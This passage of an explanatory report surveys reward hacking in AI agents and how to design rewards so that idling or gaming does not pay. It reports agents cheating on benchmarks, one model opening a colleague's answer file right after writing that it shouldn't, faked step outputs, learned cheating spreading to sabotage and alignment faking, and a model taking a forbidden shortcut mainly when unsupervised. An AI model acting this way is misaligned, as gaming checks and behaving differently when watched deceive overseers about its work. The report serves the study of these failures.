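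Anthropic's models changed in the opposite direction within a single generation. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of cases on average over the nine categories other than flattery, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 11%, though the figures don't show what Anthropic changed. Opus 5 evidently understood when it was about to cheat. In one protein-design run, after seven of its own designs had failed, it wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, then opened the colleague's file with its next command.

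These studies support the first argument better than the second. Agents need some competence to game a specification, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers probably makes them more likely to do it. Beyond that, models of similar ability differ so much in how often they game specifications that capability alone is a poor predictor of it.

### Why the rates differ between benchmarks

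On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. According to the company's announcement, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest reward-hacking rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, reports rates over 25 scenarios ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the same figures and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places.

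One scenario in 25 is 4%, so a rate of 0.8% must come from averaging several attempts at each scenario or from partial scores. The announcement's list of the lowest-scoring models doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two sets of figures may come from different versions of the results. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI companies.

Four agents have results both on the tracker and from Phan and colleagues:

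| Agent | Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | between 0.7% and 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Roughly the same agents cheat most in both sources, but GPT-6 Astra's rate is at least five times as high in one as in the other. Both rates depend on which opportunities to cheat the researchers planted and what they counted as cheating, so neither is the model's true rate.

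Phan and colleagues count an attempt to cheat even if it fails. Thaman counts any run that triggers one of his rules, including runs that also reach the right answer. Zhao and colleagues report a difference between two test scores, so a gap of 20 points doesn't mean that an agent cheated in 20% of its runs. The percentages are also taken from different totals. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by an AI safety institute, cites an audit by the software company Cursor, which judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successful attempts on one coding benchmark. That percentage excludes failed attempts.

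The measured rate of gaming may also depend on how it is detected. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detection methods on programming problems: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measure depends entirely on hidden tests, so the two studies could classify the same program differently.

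Small changes in set-up can matter more than the choice of model. Phan and colleagues found that the average rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6% with the company's own tools to 96.6% with a general-purpose set. Changing one sentence in the instructions for a chess task cut cheating sharply. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and a judge found reward hacking in 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents. But instructions that stressed valid results lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points.

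A rate from one benchmark is therefore useful for comparing models under the same conditions or for following successive versions of a model. The difference between Thaman's 13.9% and the tracker's 62.8% does not show that cheating has quadrupled.

### Old gridworlds in a new form

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, avoided some of these problems by using an old test with exact scoring. They turned the grid puzzles in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Leike and colleagues, into text for language models. In some puzzles, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward records whether it behaved as the designer wanted. The instructions listed the available moves but not the goal.

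In one grid, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, and a supervisor, when present, punishes the agent for taking it. The designer wants the agent to stay off the square whether or not the supervisor is there, but none of the four models tested did. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points of observed reward and 13.4 points of hidden reward.

Another grid copies the boat race, with rewards for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow, while a Qwen model trained to reason completed laps. Some failures came from missing information. When Çağatan and Zhao told a second Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, still below the 48 that the reasoning model scored without that instruction.

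A good hidden score could also be an accident. In a grid with a square that may shut the agent down, the designer wants an agent that doesn't avoid the shutdown. The reasoning model had an excellent hidden score of 41, but its written reasoning showed that it mistook the square for an object to collect. It entered the square, was shut down, and concluded that it had collected the object. A more capable model that recognised the square might have avoided it, so a model's safety score can fall when its understanding improves.

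Çağatan and Zhao then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four did so badly that there was no gap between the observed and hidden rewards, but training created one. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding habit almost at once, and training reinforced it before they had tried anything better. On the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to go back and forth over an arrow, which earned about 22 points of observed reward and almost no hidden reward. The earlier model that completed laps had earned 24 observed points, so switching to laps would have raised their observed reward only slightly. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the habit, and a longer memory of past moves didn't help.

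Larger models did improve on the supervisor grid. The hidden reward was near zero for the two smallest models, about 10 in the better runs at 7 billion parameters, and about 25 at 14 billion. Çağatan and Zhao write that the gap between observed and hidden reward narrowed at the largest size, but in their rounded figures it is 15 points for both of the larger models. The 14-billion model's observed reward was about 40, close to the maximum, so it can't have been punished often. It still lost hidden reward, which suggests that it had learned to take the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was away. That run stopped before training had finished.

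### Is inaction common among these behaviours?

Most of the gaming in these studies is active. The table separates it from cases in which an agent gained by leaving something undone or stopping early.

| Study | Mainly active | At least partly passive |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | | Holding cars on the slip road |
| *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* | Inventing a summary, recording invalid sales, fitting code to a wrong test | Not giving unhappy customers the link for rating the service; telling a user to ignore an email about a rival assistant |
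| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Reading leaked answers, altering the measurement | Skipping required steps and making up the results |
| Zhao and colleagues | Memorising test outputs | Leaving features unconnected |
| Phan and colleagues | Opening somebody else's answer | |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Taking the shortcut, going back and forth over an arrow | Walking into water to end the episode |

Some partly passive exploits are common. The most common category in Thaman's benchmark, at 31% of exploits, was skipping steps and faking their output. But these agents skipped only selected pieces of work and did something else instead. None of the studies describes a leading model that gamed its score by doing nothing.

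Walking into water is the behaviour most like the older examples of agents that quit. On one grid, the agent must cross an island to reach a goal and loses a point for every step. The smaller models learned to head for the water, which ends the episode. This is termination bias in an agent that hasn't found the goal. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs found it and scored close to the maximum. Capability helped here because the reward already favoured reaching the goal.

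In three of the eight settings built by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the honest choice was to stop because part of the task was impossible. For example, a correct program cannot pass a wrong test, and an empty file cannot be summarised. When the instructions offered a way to skip the impossible part, gaming fell sharply in models from OpenAI and xAI and stayed level or rose slightly in the others. On data entry, it fell below 3% for every model except Grok, where it was 7%.

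The benchmarks are also poor at detecting idleness. An agent that did nothing would never open a forbidden file, record an invalid sale or invent a summary, so its exploit rate would be zero in all eight of those settings. It would also have no gap on the programming tasks if the starter code passes neither set of tests. The licence that counts only a delivery robot's collisions has the same weakness. Thaman publishes each model's success rate beside its exploit rate, so readers can tell an honest agent from an idle one.

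### Does learned cheating spread?

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that learned to cheat while training on the company's own coding tasks. They had first trained it on synthetic documents, so it didn't discover the cheats unaided. Once it was cheating in more than about 2% of episodes, it behaved worse on all six tests of other misconduct than a model trained on the same tasks with cheating discouraged. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which summarises the study, the other misconduct included sabotage and pretending to share the developer's aims.

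In a second Anthropic study, published in August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues trained agents in environments with deliberate weaknesses. Phan and colleagues report that some of these agents went on to attack other organisations' systems in simulated tests when that raised their reward. Both experiments were designed to produce cheating, so they are evidence of what cheating can lead to, not of how often ordinary training has the same result.

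Training a model to cheat on some tasks may lead to more cheating on others if the model is more capable. The post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models fine-tuned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. Afterwards, the rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%, and the effect was greater in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were synthetic and resembled one another, which makes it easier for cheating to carry over between them.

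The model family also matters. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, and had more trouble than expected getting models to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning. The group suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry cheating over from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily when fine-tuned on examples of cheating.

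## How can a reward be designed so that inaction does not pay?

The remedy depends on why the agent is idle. If the reward already favours doing the task, the problem lies in the learning, and a designer can try potential-based shaping, a penalty curriculum or demonstrations. The reward itself needs to change when idling loses nothing, when safe behaviour earns points without any progress, or when there is a limit on harm but no minimum for success. Any of these changes can create a new low-effort optimum, and some of these optima are more dangerous than inaction.

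### Making it expensive to stand still

Some rewards instead encourage inaction. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists, among the reward terms in published work, a small bonus for every timestep without a collision, which a parked car would earn as reliably as a car that is driven well.

The most direct remedy is to deduct points for standing still. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-legged robot trained to run to a goal among obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. The reward deducts 100 points for each step in which the robot is in a collision, which gives the robot an incentive to stay still. A stall term deducts 20 points for each step in which the robot stands still more than 2 metres from the goal and isn't facing roughly towards it.

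A robot could avoid the stall term by standing still and facing the goal, but it would then miss the agile term. That term gives up to 10 points per step, in proportion to speed, for running within 105 degrees of the direction of the goal. It also gives the full 10 points for being within half a metre of the goal. Running in circles around the goal would count, because the robot would be moving at about 90 degrees to it, and would earn about 6.9 points per step at 3.1 metres per second. Staying at the goal earns more, so the reward does not encourage this robot to circle as the bicycle did.

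Most of the remaining task reward depends on where the robot is in the last second or two of the episode. Two position terms have the form

$$\frac{1}{1 + (d/\sigma)^2},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the goal and $\sigma$ is 2 metres for the lenient term and 0.5 for the strict one. A robot that stands 5 metres away throughout gets 14% of the first and 1% of the second.

A stalling penalty also changes how much risk the agent should accept. Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 points for a delivery, loses 100 for a crash and now loses 0.1 for every step it stands still away from the door. Parking for a 200-step episode loses 20 points. The beginner, which crashes on one trip in five, averages −12, so it does better to drive and gets its practice. If $G$ is the delivery reward, $C$ the crash penalty and $I$ the loss from idling, driving is worthwhile at any crash risk below

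$$q^{*} = \frac{G + I}{G + C}.$$

The stalling penalty raises this limit from about 9% to 27%. It gets the robot moving by making movement worthwhile even if the robot crashes three times as often.

### Ending episodes that make no progress

A designer can also end an idle episode early. *GeCCo* (Atanassov, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-legged robot to place its feet on a sequence of targets, with one set of targets per stage. The reward gives 10 points per step for staying alive and up to 10 more for keeping the body at the right height, so a robot that only stood still could collect up to 20 points per step. To limit this, the episode ends if the robot hasn't advanced to the next stage within eight seconds. Shuffling its feet doesn't reset the timer, because only completing a stage counts as progress.

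Ending an episode when the robot stops making progress works because the robot gains points by staying in the episode. If it loses points at each step, the same rule rewards inaction. The parked delivery robot lost 20 points over 200 steps. If the episode ends after 20 steps without progress, it loses only 2, and parking again beats the beginner's −12. The engineer could restore the earlier ranking by deducting another 18 points whenever the rule ends an episode.

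A progress limit can also stop attempts that would have succeeded. *ESPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ends a language model's attempt at a mathematics problem when the model has been choosing words that it rated well below its first choice and the critic predicts little future reward. It then counts the attempt as a failure and penalizes it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 46.3% on AIME 2024, against 45.3% for ordinary PPO, and generated about 22% fewer tokens (words or parts of words) during training. The gain in accuracy is about a third of a problem on a 30-problem test. Stopping attempts at random gave a score of only 42.4%, so it matters which attempts are stopped.

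Li and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cuts off some uncertain attempts that would have recovered. The rule also gives a model an easy way to avoid being stopped, because a model that always picks its first choice of word never triggers it, whether or not it solves the problem. They warn that penalizing every word would encourage models to narrow their choices in this way, so they apply the penalty only once, at the end of an attempt.

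### Multiplying instead of adding

Many rewards add up separate scores for progress, safety and comfort, and an idle agent can score very high on the last two. Suppose the delivery robot gets a score between 0 and 1 for each, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Robot | Progress | Safety | Smoothness | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Beginner | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
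| Skilled | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

With the weighted sum, the parked robot receives half of the maximum reward, slightly more than the beginner receives for a clumsy trip. Skilled driving still scores highest, so parking is at most a local optimum. With the product, the parked robot receives zero, so the beginner's trip scores higher than parking. The PyTorch software guide *Things to consider when debugging RL* suggests trying a product when an agent favours one component of its reward, because the easier component may have become a local optimum.

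*CaRL* (2025) uses this idea to train simulated cars. Cars are rewarded only for completing the route, and breaking a soft rule such as the speed limit multiplies that reward by a factor below one. A parked car makes no progress, so it gets no reward. Earlier researchers had found that simple rewards gave too little guidance in traffic. In *CaRL*, cars trained with the simple reward performed much better when each training mini-batch grew from 256 to 1,024 samples. They then outperformed cars trained with a complex additive reward, which had not benefited in the same way.

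Multiplying reward components can slow early learning because the product is tiny when an agent does badly on all of them. With five components at 0.1 each, the product is 0.00001, and doubling one component adds only 0.00001. The same change would raise the average of the five by 0.02, two thousand times as much. If progress is zero, improvements in safety or smoothness don't change the product.

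*SCOPE-RL* (2026), which trains language models to reason, multiplies a score for useful steps by $1 - \lambda r$ for each of four kinds of poor step, where $r$ is the share of steps of that kind and $\lambda$ is less than 1. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a solution in which half of the steps are redundant keeps 75% of its score. Because $\lambda$ is less than 1, each factor stays above zero, so one kind of poor step can't remove the whole reward. An answer with no useful steps still gets nothing, however short it is.

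This kind of reward can encourage recklessness instead. As with OpenAI's reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, no attempt can score lower than a useless one, so a robot that crashes on nine trips in ten still averages more than one that stays parked. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real street the designer needs a separate limit on crashes.

### Paying for good conduct only when the answer is right

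A designer can also add the task score to the reward directly and multiply only the other terms by it. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer questions with a search tool. When he rewarded only correctness, the model answered from memory when it should have searched. He added a score for relying on the retrieved text and deducted points for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, but exact matches on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected the limit on response length and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

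The revised reward is

$$r = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,B,$$

where $F$ is the overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, $B$ is the total of the other terms and $\sigma(F) = 1/(1+e^{-F})$. The multiplier on $B$ is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 for an overlap of one half and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A wrong answer can no longer earn points for looking well researched.

Verma says this stopped the hacking. His later comparison supports a weaker claim, since an agent trained without the multiplier survived but did worse. He also warns that the multiplier removes almost all the extra guidance if nearly every answer is wrong. He recommends starting with example answers, partial credit or easier questions.

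The multiplier removes deductions as well as bonuses, so a wrong answer scores zero whether the model ran twenty searches or none. A correct answer with more than about 1.37 points in deductions therefore scores below a wrong one.

### Requiring a minimum of success

A parked robot satisfies any limit on crashes, and the cleaning robot's cap on cheating had the same gap. A designer can close it by minimising harm while requiring some success:

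$$\min_\pi C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge m,$$

where $C$ is the expected harm, $J$ measures success at the task and $m$ is the minimum. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) used this form for a simulated four-legged robot, which had to use as little electrical power as possible while keeping its forward speed above a lower bound. Training adjusted the weight on speed automatically. The robot used less power, and exceeded the required speed by less, than one trained with a fixed penalty on power.

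With a minimum delivery requirement, the optimal policy is to deliver only the minimum. Suppose the delivery robot gets one order a day and has to deliver on at least 60% of days. A skilled robot with a 1% crash risk per trip would go out on about 61% of days and stay parked on the rest, because more trips would only add crashes. If the city wants more deliveries, the engineer has to raise the minimum or reward the extra ones.

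A minimum success rate can also force a bad driver onto the street. To deliver on 60% of days, the beginner has to go out on 75% of days, and it crashes on 15% of all days. It can't reach a minimum of 90%, because it succeeds on at most 80% of days. An algorithm that adjusts the weights automatically would then keep raising the weight on success until crashes hardly mattered, and the beginner would go out every day, which is the most dangerous behaviour available to it.

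Suppose the engineer adds a limit of crashes on 5% of days. If the robot goes out on a fraction $x$ of days with crash risk $q$, it needs

$$x(1-q) \ge 0.6 \quad\text{and}\quad xq \le 0.05,$$

which is possible only if $q$ is at most 1/13, or about 7.7%. The beginner can't satisfy both, so one weight pushes it out of the depot while the other pushes it back. *CSPO* (2026) notes that standard updates that start from a policy outside the limits may overshoot and oscillate. Even a robot that has reached the limit can be hard to improve, because, as *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a step that raises the reward may also raise the cost.

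An agent may fail to meet its constraints during training even when they can be met. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that whether an agent can meet its constraints depends on the state, the constraint and the policy together. For example, the skilled robot can meet these two constraints on an ordinary street even though the beginner can't.

If even the best driver can't meet both requirements, somebody has to decide which one to relax. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) proves a version of this trade-off for limits that the agent has to estimate as it learns. Compared with fixed limits, cautious estimates lead to fewer violations but more lost reward, and optimistic estimates have the opposite effect. On the crowded street, where every driver crashes on one trip in five, the sensible choice is to keep the robot parked and give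 the parcel to a human courier. The system should still record the order as undelivered by the robot, so that staying parked isn't mistaken for success.

### When the agent keeps busy instead

Rewarding activity produces busywork. If the delivery robot loses 0.1 points for each step it stands still, it can avoid the penalty by driving back and forth on empty pavement. This scores 0, compared with −20 for parking and −12 for the beginner's driving. It delivers no more parcels than parking does, and it drains the battery.

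The engineer could instead deduct the 0.1 points for any step that brings the robot no closer to the door than it has already been. Pacing over the same ground would then lose almost as many points as parking. But the robot would also lose points for waiting for a gap in the traffic, or for taking a detour that starts by leading away from the door.

Verma's search agent, a language model, shows a similar pattern. When the reward was based only on overlap with the correct answer, the model made many redundant searches and training collapsed. His explanation is that an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so the number of searches drifts upwards unless something discourages it. This is plausible, but at about step 250 he had paused the test that removed only the deduction for tool calls, so we can't tell how much that deduction matters by itself.

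### How often experts get it wrong

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who know reinforcement learning can avoid such mistakes. In their small grid world, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

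Thirty participants from four American research universities had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function had only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Seventeen participants were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates, so "expert" here includes people who had taken one thorough course.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it matched the best policy for the real score. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed. Only 47% passed in every layout, so the other 53% failed to describe the task.

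One participant set the reward at −1 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty and 1 when it was neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever without eating, for 0.3 points per step, even though the rewards seem to rank the four conditions sensibly. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent has only about a 39% chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. If it becomes thirsty, it loses a point for every step of the walk back to the water.

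In the study by Booth and colleagues, 83% of participants rated how good each condition was, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The researchers trace many of the faults in the participants' rewards to this way of thinking. Nearly all participants (97%) also added guidance to the reward, although every available algorithm could have learned from the plain score.

The second problem was overfitting, where a reward suits one algorithm and works badly with others. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants they could assess this way (68%), an earlier reward clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. This figure may be too high, because a difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode out of 200, counted as clear, and there were several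 chances per participant to find one.

Their computer experiments are stronger evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and found almost no correlation between the functions' rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. In another experiment, one reward function scored about 232,000 points with one algorithm and 107 with another. The difference was less extreme but still large in thirty further runs. An engineer who sees an idle agent and rewrites the reward may therefore be adapting it to one algorithm's weaknesses. All these results come from a single simple task.

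### Learning the reward from people or models

Instead of writing a reward, a designer can train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the model's total rewards for two clips, the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

Training a reward model on people's choices between clips of equal length can leave the incentive to idle undetermined. If every clip lasts 30 steps, adding 1 point to the reward for each step raises both clips' totals by 30, so the difference between them and the predicted choices stay the same. The choices therefore don't determine whether an ordinary step should be worth +1 or −1. But when episodes vary in length, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode (survival bias), and a negative one rewards it for ending the episode early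 (termination bias). The designer has to set the constant separately or collect comparisons between complete episodes.

Inaction is also hard to recognize in short clips. In a three-second video, a parked delivery robot looks safe and one edging past a pedestrian looks risky, but neither clip shows whether the parcel arrived. Booth and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Knox and Stone that non-experts giving feedback also judge each moment by itself and largely ignore how rewards accumulate.

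Whether people penalise inaction seems to depend on what they are judging. Anthropic's crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, but when OpenAI's reviewers were asked which response was more helpful, they more often preferred safe help to a refusal. Models used as judges can also be unreliable, as WebArena's was when judging empty replies. A designer who wants raters to penalise inaction should show them the whole attempt and ask whether it accomplished the task.

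Programs can also search for reward functions automatically, with a language model writing the candidates. But the search still needs a score to judge which reward produced the best agent. If an idle agent scores well, the search may keep a reward that trains idle agents. Automated search can also repeat the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. They note that automated methods usually choose the reward before tuning the algorithm, and suggest searching for both together. Their test would work equally well on rewards written by language models, and would show how the models compare with human designers, 53% of whom failed it.

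### Checking a reward before training

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions, most of which need no training. An engineer could combine several of them with the degenerate-agent check, in the following order.

The first step is to write down everything that affects the return. For the delivery robot on an ordinary street, this means the 10 points for a delivery, the −100 for a crash, the discount factor of 0.99, and the rule that the episode ends after a delivery, a crash, or 200 steps. Knox and colleagues treat a missing detail, such as the discount factor or the rules for ending an episode, as a warning sign.

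The next step is to check that every outcome people care about has a term in the reward, and that there is at least one term an idle agent does not earn. The delivery reward passes this check, but the city's licence counts only collisions, so it fails and needs no further analysis.

The next step is to decide how sensible people would rank a few policies, before calculating the returns. The list should include an idle agent, a busy but useless one, a beginner, and a slow, careful one. The table leaves out discounting and also shows the effect of deducting 0.1 points for every step without progress.

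| Policy | Crash risk | Original points | With the no-progress penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient driving, waits 50 steps for gaps | 0.1% | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| Prompt driving | 1% | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Parking | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Pacing | 0 | 0 | about −20 |
| Beginner's driving | 20% | −12 | −12 |

Most people would rank patient driving first and the beginner last, and the original points give the same ranking. With the penalty, prompt driving scores higher than patient driving and the beginner scores higher than a parked robot, so the engineer should drop the penalty on this street.

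The next step after the ranking is to calculate the crash risk at which driving and parking score the same. With the current penalty it is about 9%, which no city would allow. If the city's limit is 1%, the crash penalty has to be 990, because 10/(10 + 990) is 1%. Patient driving then averages 9.0 points, prompt driving 0 and the beginner's driving −190.

The engineer should then repeat the calculations under different conditions, because many of the rewards in the study by Booth and colleagues failed only in the harder layouts. With the discount factor included, a patient trip of 60 steps is still worth about 4.9 points, which is more than parking earns. With a time limit of 50 steps, the patient robot would never arrive. On the crowded street, parking has the highest return, as it should. If the engineer adds a new term, they need to redo all of these calculations and also calculate the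 return of the policy that would exploit the new term most easily.

Training is the last step, and any terms added to help the robot learn should go in a separate reward. Knox and colleagues found these shaping terms mixed into the reward in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. They recommend defining the true reward separately and reporting the return both with and without shaping. The delivery robot will need help learning, because an untrained robot that averages −190 would soon learn to park. The engineer can start training from demonstrations or raise the crash penalty gradually, and should try more than one algorithm. If one algorithm produces a robot that stays parked and another produces one that drives patiently, the reward values don't need to change.
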